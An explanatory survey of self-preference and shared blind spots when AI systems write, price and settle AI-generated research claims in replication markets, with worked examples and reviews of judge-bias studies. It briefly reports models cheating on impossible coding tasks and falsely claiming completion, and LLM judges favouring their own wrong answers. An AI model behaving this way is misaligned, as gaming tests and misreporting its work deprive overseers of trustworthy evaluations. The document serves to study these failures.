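# Self-preference and shared blind spots when AI systems price AI-generated research claims

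## How research claims are priced, and where AI systems come in

A replication market is a prediction market for scientific findings. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a published result holds up when retested, and the price is an estimate of how likely that is. Researchers in psychology and economics have run such markets since 2012, with human traders betting on the work of human authors. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft whole research papers, review papers, forecast results and trade. When the same model, or closely related models, both write and price a claim, the price can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. The model may favour work like its own, and it may overlook the same mistakes it made as an author.

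### From a finding to a contract

Traders in such a market bet on a research claim, which is a statement of a finding precise enough that a later test could support or contradict it. For example, "This training method cuts the rate of false statements by 20% on questions of this type" is precise enough, but "This training method makes models more honest" is not. Most papers contain several claims, so someone has to choose which one to use. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pools data from four replication markets and describes how the organisers of one, in experimental economics, chose. They took the most central finding of each paper. If several were equally central, they preferred a result about efficiency, then one from the last experiment, and drew at random if there was still a tie.

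A replication is a new test of a claim, usually with new data. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from reproduction, which means getting the same numbers from the same data and code. AI researchers have often used the two words the other way round (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020, *Replication Markets*), so a contract on an AI paper has to specify which test it uses. The difference matters in AI, where rerunning shared code takes little effort. A rerun can confirm that the number in the table is right without showing that the method works on anything else.

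The contract must also define a successful replication. Three of the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The fourth used very large samples and a much stricter significance threshold. Even a careful replication can miss a real effect, and Liu and colleagues call a single replication only a proxy for the truth.

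The contract pays $1 if the claim replicates and nothing if it does not. A trader who gives the claim a 70% chance should be willing to pay up to 70 cents. If the price is 55 cents, she expects to gain 15 cents on each contract, and her buying pushes the price up. Once no trader sees a bargain, the price is roughly the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. In the four pooled markets, traders bought from an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price by a fixed formula. Gordon and colleagues accept, "with some caveats", that the price can be read as a probability. One obvious caveat is that a rich trader moves the price further than a poor one who knows more.

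To settle a market, its operators check the replication result against the contract's rule and pay the traders. Settlement is expensive, and most claims never reach it. Liu and colleagues ran markets for SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to rate the credibility of about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The programme expected to replicate only roughly 250 studies. Traders who can guess which claims will be tested have little reason to think about the others. If prices help decide what to test, traders also have a reason to manipulate prices so that the claims they have bet on get tested. Liu and colleagues address this with a decision market, in which a partly random rule tied to the prices chooses the claims to test.

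### Telling a good price from a bad one

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A market that prices ten claims at 0.70 each is calibrated at that price if seven replicate, and overprices them if only four do. The four pooled markets overpriced their 103 findings, with an average closing price of 0.63 and a replication rate of 49%.

The Brier score measures a price's accuracy as the squared difference between the price and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A price of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the claim replicates and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. If ten claims are priced at 0.70 and seven replicate, the average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Pricing every claim at 0.50 scores 0.25, the usual baseline for a forecaster with no information.

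A market can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in choosing between claims. If half of all claims replicate and the market prices every claim at 0.50, its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.25. Good overall calibration can also hide an AI pricer's bias towards its own claims. Suppose it prices twenty claims at 0.70, ten of its own and ten from elsewhere, and six of its own and eight of the others replicate. Overall, 70% of the claims replicate, which matches the price, so the bias shows up only when the claims are sorted by author.

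### Generator, pricer and settler

An AI system can hold three roles around a contract. The generator produces the claim and the paper behind it. A pricer is any system whose judgement moves the price, whether it trades, runs the market maker or supplies the score that others trade on. The settler decides whether the claim held up. Machines already do versions of the last two jobs on papers by human authors. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, ten teams built automated methods that made predictions about 132 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes work close to a settler's. SAI Labs had AI agents extract the main claims from 168 papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, rerun the experiments where possible and compare results. Of the 92 papers with at least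 five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, though a failure may come from an error by the agent rather than a problem with the paper.

We will use one example throughout, with invented figures. An AI research agent tries several training methods meant to make a language model say fewer false things. An LLM judge, a model asked to score outputs, reads 1,000 answers from each version. It counts 250 false answers from the original model and 200 from the version trained with the best-scoring method, so the agent writes a paper claiming that the method cuts the rate of false statements by 20%. But the same judge was used both to choose the method and to measure its success. Suppose the method mostly taught the model to add careful-sounding qualifications to its errors, which makes this judge miss them. Human fact-checkers would find 250 false answers from the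 original model and 235 from the trained version, a cut of only 6%. The inflation is partly systematic, because the method that best hid errors from the judge was more likely to be selected, and the same weakness in the judge then inflated its final score.

How a market treats this claim depends heavily on the contract. If the replication reuses the judge, it will probably find a 20% cut again. If human fact-checkers do the counting but any significant cut counts as success, a large enough replication will detect the 6% cut and the contract will pay. A sensible contract would require a cut of at least, say, 10% on new questions, with humans counting. One person quoted in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (Ahart, 2026) warns that a market may only reflect "the way a contract happens to be written".

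Suppose an LLM prices the sensible version of the contract and pays 80 cents, which is far too much. One possible cause is self-preference, where the pricer is the same model that wrote the paper and rates its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Another is family preference, the same tendency towards output from a different model that has the same developer or base model. A third is a shared blind spot, where the pricer reads that one judge did both jobs but, like the generator, does not identify this as a problem. A shared blind spot doesn't involve favouritism, so the pricer would pay the same 80 cents for a human-written paper with the same flaw.

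Two hypothetical changes to the paper help distinguish self-preference from a shared blind spot. If the price drops when an equally flawed paper comes from an unrelated author, some kind of preference was at work. If the price stays the same when the author is kept but the flaw is repaired, by having a second judge do the scoring, the pricer missed the flaw. One pricer can have both problems. Models from rival developers can also share a blind spot, since they may have learned from much the same text.

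*The Age of AI Agents* puts the general difficulty in a phrase: using AI to verify AI "creates a recursive trust problem".

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that machine verification would itself need verifying, and that the chain ends only at human judgement. In a replication market, the chain can also end at the result of a new experiment, provided that the settler does not have the same weakness as the generator and the pricer.

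### Papers that AI systems write and review

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to review. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with university partners. The system proposes research ideas in machine learning and discards those too close to published work. It then writes code and runs experiments in four stages, following many variants in parallel. At the end of each stage, an LLM evaluator picks the most promising variant as the starting point for the next. The system then writes up the results as a conference paper. Finally, an Automated Reviewer produces five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and merges them into one verdict.

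In the more autonomous version, OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and OpenAI's o4-mini powers the reviewer. Because OpenAI models both generate the ideas and review the papers, family preference could affect the scores. Yamada and colleagues rely on those scores for their finding that newer models produce better papers. They checked the reviewer against human accept-or-reject decisions, and its agreement with them was comparable to the agreement between human reviewers. However, those decisions concerned conference submissions in general, not the AI Scientist's own output.

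As an outside test, the team picked three manuscripts by hand from a larger output and submitted them to a 2025 workshop. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. The workshop accepted 70% of papers, and one of the three manuscripts scored above the acceptance threshold, with an average of 6.33. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, required each paper's main author to be an AI system, with humans as advisers at most. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three LLM reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more, without seeing the LLM reviews, and the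 organisers accepted 48 based on both sets of reviews.

The AI authors and reviewers came largely from the same model families. OpenAI's GPT models are credited as authors on 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude models on a third each (some papers credit several). The organisers foresaw that an AI reviewer might miss an AI author's mistake, so in the Agents4Science rules they promised to make reviews public, have a human panel assess the top papers, and invite the community to point out errors. The human panel is the strongest of these checks, but it saw only papers that the LLM reviewers had already rated highly. It did not review the other 174, so the conference cannot show which papers the LLM reviewers wrongly rejected.

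A larger experiment followed in 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) that nearly 1,000 AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks on the platform alphaXiv, and that one laboratory started a journal with AI authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers there reran experiments as well as reading the text, which is an improvement on only scoring a manuscript. The comparison with human work is harder to trust. Two AI judges, blind to authorship, gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and comparable human papers 7.00, but it is unclear from the scores alone whether the agents' experiments were better or the judges preferred AI-written papers.

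### No running market yet

As of late 2026 there appears to be no running market in which AI systems price AI-generated research claims, but there are proposals. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that as hypotheses become nearly free to generate, the money and laboratory time to test them are scarce, and that markets should help allocate both. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) sketches a market on individual claims in which prices would guide checking without certifying truth. It also specifies that several agents sharing a model or training data "would not count as independent confirmation". A similar platform, Science Beach, is already running, though it has no contracts. As described in Molecule's *What happens when you give scientific AI agents a research forum*, AI agents post hypotheses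 there, other agents and humans criticise them, and scores help identify candidates for laboratory tests.

The closest example of the full arrangement is a small simulation in Takagi's *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?* An AI research agent had produced 35 claims. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, each given a role such as sceptic or optimist, estimated the probability that each claim was correct, and the average served as the price. On the 17 claims with a usable outcome, the Brier score was 0.177, against 0.25 for chance. But chance is a weak baseline here, because the calibration table implies that roughly seven in ten of these claims counted as verified, and a forecaster who knew that share and gave it as the probability for every claim would have scored about 0.2. For claims still under investigation, Takagi also used the research agent's own confidence as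 the outcome, so the agent that generated the claims partly settled them too. Takagi acknowledges this circularity.

Evidence about such a market therefore has to come from studies of its parts, which differ from the whole in important ways. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) has ten LLM agents trade with play money, but on quiz questions with known answers, so every contract settles immediately. Chakravorti and colleagues ran live markets on real replications with both human and algorithmic traders. But their algorithms are betting rules trained on 402 past replications and 41 measured features of each paper, and humans wrote the papers. Studies of AI reviewers do cover AI-written papers, but the reviewers don't bet money on their scores, and there is usually no later experiment that could prove the scores wrong.

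## Tracing where the same model judges twice

Before measuring bias, a market operator can find where it could enter by listing every judgement behind a price, from the choice of the research idea to the settlement of the contract, and recording which model or person made each one.

### A map of the judgements

Most claims pass through six steps: choosing the idea, running the experiment, selecting results, writing up, pricing and settling. At each step, the operator records the judgement, who or what made it, and the information it was based on. For a model, the record should include the exact version, the developer, the base model, whatever the developer has published about the training data, and any reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs during training). Two models with different names may have been trained with the same reward model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026)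 point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that both would then inherit its biases. Developers seldom publish much about training data. Where an entry is blank, it is safer to treat two models as related until someone has measured how often they make the same errors.

The experiment usually needs several entries, because tasks that look mechanical contain many small judgement calls. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a finer list of steps that divides AI research and development into over sixty tasks.

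Human names are most likely to appear near the top of the map, where the research question is chosen. Anthropic, assessing its own model, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. Having a human pick the question does little to make the later judgements independent of each other.

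To apply the map to the running example, suppose the research agent and the market's pricer both run on model A. The judge that counts false answers runs on model B, a smaller model from the same developer.

| Step | Judgement | Made by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the idea | Which training methods are worth trying | Model A |
| Running the experiment | Which of the 1,000 answers are false | Model B |
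| Selecting results | Which method did best | Model A, using model B's counts |
| Writing up | What to claim and which weaknesses to mention | Model A |
| Pricing | How likely the claim is to meet the contract | Model A, using the paper |
| Settling | Which answers to new questions are false | Human fact-checkers |

Using the same model twice is a problem when its later judgement is supposed to check an earlier one. Model A both chose the idea and wrote the paper, but this is not a problem because nobody relies on the writing as a check on the idea. Model B's counts, however, both selected the winning method and measured how good it was. Model A also priced the paper it had written, which allows self-preference. As pricer, it had to decide whether one judge could safely both select the method and measure it, which it had already accepted as author.

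Based on the table, using a different judge for the final measurement would remove most of the inflation in the 20% figure. A pricer from another developer would remove self-preference and probably family preference, though it might still overlook the double use of the judge. Changing the pricer would not help with anything the paper leaves out, such as the number of methods the agent tried and dropped, because the pricer sees only the paper.

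### What settlement does to a shared error

The contract in the example should pay nothing when fact-checkers settle it, yet the market prices it at 80 cents. What happens to this error depends on who settles the claims and how many they settle.

If an outside test settles every claim, it exposes the error. The buyers lose their 80 cents, and the price gets a very poor Brier score of 0.64. But the test may take months, and in the meantime the high price may have led a funder to pay for follow-up work or other research agents to build on the method.

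If an outside test settles only some claims, the error can survive in the rest. The SCORE programme expected to replicate only about one paper in twelve. At that rate, a market with sixty claims that share the flaw would test about five of them. The other fifty-five would keep their high prices unless someone worked out why the five failed and checked the rest for the same flaw. A map for each claim makes that search much easier because it lists every paper in which one judge did both jobs.

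How the operator picks claims to test also matters, because a shared blind spot makes pricers agree. An operator with a small budget might reasonably start with the claims on which pricers disagree most, but would then test the claims affected by a shared blind spot last. A random draw at least gives those claims the same chance of being tested as any other.

If an AI system with the same blind spot settles the claims, the market's record never shows the error. Suppose the operator saves money by replacing the fact-checkers with model B, which again finds a 20% cut. The contract pays $1, and the price of 0.80 gets an excellent Brier score of 0.04. A trader who noticed the flaw and gave the claim a 10% chance scores 0.81 and loses money on every contract she sold. The market's record improves whether she leaves or learns to predict model B instead of the facts.

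Mixing model and human settlement can also make bad prices look accurate. Suppose a market prices twenty false claims at 0.80. Model B settles fifteen and pays on all of them, while humans settle five and pay on none. The payout rate is 75%, close to the price, even though every claim is false. The operator would see the problem only by separating Model B's settlements from the humans'.

### When the traders supply the evidence

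A market can also be designed so that settlement depends on its participants. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that many questions, such as whether a scientific finding is replicable, have no set date on which the answer becomes known. It proposes a market where traders can submit evidence as well as bets. An outside event can still settle the market, but if there is none, the submitted evidence decides the outcome.

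The market closes once it has collected a fixed number, K, of pieces of evidence. Each piece either supports or counts against each possible outcome, and an outcome's score, θ, is the fraction of the K pieces that support it. The market then draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ/τ). A lower temperature, τ, gives the evidence more weight. Suppose 80 of 100 pieces support "the claim holds" and the other 20 support "the claim fails". Then "holds" wins 95% of the time if τ = 0.2 and 65% of the time if τ = 1.

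The lottery is meant to limit manipulation, since a trader might withhold evidence that hurts her bet. Hossain and colleagues prove that if she has m of the K pieces of evidence, withholding some of them can shift the probabilities she expects by at most m/(τK), summed over all outcomes. For a trader with 10 of the 100 pieces and two outcomes, this means at most 5 percentage points on each outcome when τ = 1, and 25 points when τ = 0.2. The drawback is that at τ = 1, even unanimous evidence wins only 73% of the time.

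The proof covers a single trader who withholds evidence, so it doesn't protect against many honest traders who make the same mistake. Suppose ten agents each submit ten reruns of the example experiment, on different questions but all scored by model B. All 100 pieces of evidence support a false claim, even though nobody has hidden anything.

The meaning of the price also changes. Hossain and colleagues distinguish a trader's belief about the question from her belief about how the market will resolve, and she bets on the resolution. A trader who knows that the true cut is 6% should still buy at 80 cents if she expects all the evidence to show 20%. At τ = 0.2, she would win 99% of the time.

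Hossain and colleagues use an LLM judge to reject submitted evidence that is irrelevant, wrong or repeated. A trader who disagrees with a decision can stake money to challenge it and write a counter-argument, after which the same judge decides again. If the judge upholds its decision, the trader loses the money. This procedure could correct some blind spots, since a model that misses a flaw may still recognise it once someone explains it. If it doesn't, the trader has nobody else to appeal to. Hossain and colleagues concede that the judge remains "a centralized point of failure", and expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

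Even when an outside result settles the market, the judge affects who gets paid, because the market rewards evidence by how far it moves the judge's probability. A trader might submit a note explaining that model B both chose the method and measured its success. If the judge wrongly treats this as irrelevant, its probability won't change and the note will earn nothing. The trader could still profit by betting against the claim and waiting for the outside result, but the market would give her no extra incentive to share what she knew.

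*Evidence Markets* is a theoretical paper with proofs and algorithms but no trial with traders. Its main example is deciding which of several language models is best at a task, where each piece of evidence is a question with a known answer. Evidence about a scientific finding is rarely this clear-cut, so the judge would have more to decide.

### Why checks may miss an AI system's errors

The running example assumes that the pricer misses the generator's mistake. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, give reasons to expect this kind of failure. They examine a plan to have AI agents do more and more alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Such a programme produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Like a market price,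 it condenses a lot of research, much of it by AI systems, into one probability. Bowkis and colleagues assume throughout that the research agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a much more capable one. If people's approval is the training signal on such tasks, training removes only the errors that people notice.

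Suppose a model's drafts contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80 and miss 20, and that training on their feedback cuts the 80 to 8 but leaves the 20 unchanged. The drafts now have 28 errors instead of 100, but reviewers miss 71% of them instead of 20%, so a clean review is weaker evidence that a paper is sound than it was before training.

The evidence for this step is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs by AI systems, and developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models produce work that looks better than it is. They can't show that the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss, because people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still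 fairly easy to catch. They infer the rest of the step from how training works.

AI errors may also look unlike human ones, so reviewers may not think to check for them. In a hypothetical example, an agent saves a test for deceptive behaviour under a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a human reviewer might not look at the file name. The claim that such mistakes will be common and hard for human reviewers to spot is a prediction. An AI pricer could do better than a human reviewer because it might know the typical mistakes of AI systems well, or worse because it might make them itself.

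Bowkis and colleagues then turn from single papers to groups of papers. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods will tend to make the same errors, and human reviewers and common research methods add further correlations. Their argument here is based mostly on the systems' shared origins, though other researchers have measured how often different models make the same errors.

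If errors are correlated, even papers that state their uncertainty honestly can add up to an overconfident conclusion. Suppose ten papers each support the safety of a system, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose that about half of each paper's risk comes from one assumption that all ten share. There is then about a 10% chance that the assumption is false and all ten are wrong together. Each paper's 20% is still correct, but anyone who treated the errors as independent would underestimate the chance that all ten are wrong by a factor of about a million. The size of the shared risk in practice is uncertain and may be hard to measure, since papers can depend on each other in ways that comparing them in pairs would not reveal.

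The same arithmetic applies to a trader who reads ten AI-written papers supporting one claim. A market that prices each paper's claim separately avoids some of the problem, but the problem returns when someone bases a single decision on all ten prices.

### Does iteration correct shared errors?

Human scientists share biases too, and science has corrected many of them, an objection that Bowkis and colleagues raise themselves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this kind of iteration works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology.

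They answer that alignment research lacks safe feedback, so the agents' judgement would have to be right the first time. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error, and the result could be catastrophic.

This seems a good answer for a decision to release a far more powerful system, but it is much weaker for most of the claims that a replication market would price. Fact-checkers can retest the training method in the running example without endangering anyone. Researchers can also safely retest many claims in alignment research, such as how often an existing model cheats on a coding task. But nobody can safely test the inference from today's systems to a more powerful one, so a contract on that inference would have no outside settlement before the decision it was meant to inform.

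Iteration also works only if later studies add something new. If a hundred follow-up studies of the training method all use model B to count false answers, they will probably all find a cut of about 20%, and the claim will look very well supported. Human scientists also reuse flawed instruments, but AI agents could run the hundred studies much faster. They could run studies with different judges and questions just as quickly, and then the speed would help. Which kind of study they run depends on what the market accepts as a replication.

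### Anthropic's rating of its own research

A current case of self-assessment is the index Anthropic published in September 2026 of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the measured work reached AL5.

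Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the company's own models made the ratings. They worked from internal records, which included Slack messages and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Tracing the judgements would therefore show Claude doing much of the research, Anthropic's models rating how much of it Claude did, and no outside test to check the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

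The ratings could be wrong in either direction. The 26% would be too high if the model gave Claude too much credit or overlooked direction that people gave in conversation and never wrote down. But the records could also understate Claude's part if staff report its work as their own. If the same model rated both months by the same standard, a constant bias would be unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the trend is easier to believe than the level.

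Replacing the AI raters with Anthropic's staff would not settle the matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions (METR, 2026). More recently, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because they took little effort and one person's gain in speed doesn't carry over to the whole company.

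METR had much better access for its next assessment, published in November 2026. It examined internal data and interviewed staff over about eleven weeks. Infobae reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. This supports the idea that AI is doing more of the research, but it doesn't confirm the 26%, which is the share of work that Claude leads rather than a measure of the pace of progress.

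The assessment also found that Anthropic had erred by claiming too little. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration.

Readers can't fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder for others to check.

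A direct test of the 26% would be simple to design. People from outside the company would rate a random sample of the same tasks, with access to the staff who did them but not to the models' ratings. Anthropic says it plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor the index, and they could run this test.

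## Measuring whether a model favours its own output

The simplest test for self-preference is to show a judge model pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model, and count how often it picks its own. This count is easy to misread because a strong model should often pick its own answer. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems and its rival solves 30%, even a fair judge would choose the stronger model's answer most of the time.

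Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers to measure how much of this preference is deserved. They tested eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers to maths problems, general-knowledge questions and short programming tasks with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4o. The judges did not see which model had written each answer, and they could declare a tie. LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Chen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge picked a different answer each time.

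These are the results for four of the judges on the maths problems. The last two columns cover only comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct.

| Judge | Picked its own answer, all comparisons | Was right when it picked its own | Picked its own when only the rival was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 97% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 97% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27% | 81% | 64% |
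| Llama-3.2-3B | 8% | 52% | 33% |

The simple count ranks Qwen2.5-72B as the most biased judge here and Llama-3.2-3B as the least. But when one answer was right and the other wrong, Qwen2.5-72B identified the right one 92% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B only 52%. An operator who chose a pricer by the simple count would therefore choose the worst judge of the four. Across all eleven judges, models that were better at a task picked their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on each of the three tasks.

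The last column is worrying because it shows that Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time when it was wrong and its rival was right. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but favour themselves more when they do make one. The trend is clear for maths and general knowledge and weaker for code. The 86% figure is uncertain because it is an unweighted average over seven rivals, and the rate is 100% against five of them. Some of those rates must come from very few cases, since a strong model seldom fails on a problem that a weak rival solves.

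### Deserved and undeserved votes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the gap between how often a judge votes for its own answer and how often that answer deserves to win. They split the gap into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

- Acc, for accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
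- ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is better.

The first product is the undeserved credit the judge gives its own output, and the second is the deserved credit it does not give.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons and worse in the other 40%. The judge votes for its own answer 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. It therefore wrongly votes for itself in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all comparisons and wrongly votes against itself in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, so its bias is 10 percentage points. This equals the difference between how often it votes for itself (0.16 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 70%) and how often its answer is better (60%).

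The single number can hide how often a judge favours its own worse answers, because its two parts can cancel. If the same judge voted for its own better answers only 73% of the time, the bias would be about zero, yet the judge would still vote for 40% of its own worse answers. In a market, those answers correspond to claims that fail after the pricer has overpaid for them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

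ILSP has its own problem, because a judge that picks answers at random can appear biased. Such a judge has an ILSP and LSP of 0.5, so the formula gives a bias of 0.5 − Acc. If its own answers deserve to win 30% of the time, the measured bias is 0.20, even though the judge has no preference. Real judges don't pick at random, but they come closest to guessing on questions they could not answer themselves, and ILSP is calculated from those questions.

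### Comparing with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues solve this with a control group. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's, and find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to the rival's. The judge then compares this second losing answer with the rival's. Neither answer is the judge's own, so any support it gives the losing answer can't be self-preference. If several models qualify, the control is their average.

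In the worked example, the judge votes for its own worse answers with probability 0.40. If it votes for other models' equally bad answers with probability 0.35, only 0.05 of the 0.40 is preference for itself. Across all comparisons, the estimate of undeserved credit due to self-preference then falls from 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

The 0.35 is still a problem for a market, because it means the pricer often backs wrong answers on questions of this kind, whoever wrote them. Banning models from pricing their own papers would remove the 0.05 but not the 0.35.

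Matching answers as "equally bad" is imprecise, because two answers can both lose to a third while one is much worse than the other. In one check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only control answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's. They describe the results as consistent with the main method, and most judges' results changed little. But for Llama-3.3-70B, the average excess across the three tasks with checkable answers rose from 4 to 13 percentage points. Anyone evaluating one particular pricer should therefore match the errors as closely as possible.

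They applied the control to four earlier studies. One was the study by Chen and colleagues. The others were by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) on everyday requests, truthfulness and translation, by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) on news summaries, and by Mahbub and Feng (2025) on reading comprehension. A selection of the results shows how differently judges come out of it:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing answers | Excess over votes for other models' losing answers |
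| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | Everyday requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Everyday requests | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 still show a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers after the control, far more than the two or three expected by chance, and 21 show none or a negative one. The larger models do badly. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, still significantly favours its own answers on maths, general knowledge and code. Its maths result rests on only 20 losing answers, though, which is also a reason for caution about the 86% that Chen and colleagues found for the same model.

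The paper's abstract and introduction give incompatible meanings to its headline figure of 89.6%. In the abstract, it is the share of all self-preference covered by the results that remain significant, while in the introduction it is the share of measured self-preference that is an artefact of judges' uncertainty. The full results support the introduction. The percentage fall in self-preference averages 89.6% across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries, and 93.5% across all 54. The 28 combinations that remain significant contain only about half of the original self-preference.

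Even in the introduction's sense, 89.6% is an average of very unequal falls, including some of more than 100%, where the excess turned negative, and one of just 47%, for Gemma-2-9B on everyday requests. Over the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own losing answers about 39% of the time on average, and the average excess was about 5 points. These two figures are a better summary for an operator, who should expect a small effect on average and a large one in some models.

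The control summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, even though both lost, so GPT-4's negative results don't necessarily show a bias against its own summaries. The labels are also less reliable for tasks like summarisation, which have no single correct answer. GPT-5 judged which summaries were better, and a panel of three smaller models did the same for everyday requests, truthfulness and translation. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may be biased, and recommend human labels for future work.

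### Answers of equal quality

Another way around the problem is to use pairs of equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if the judge picked its own answer both times.

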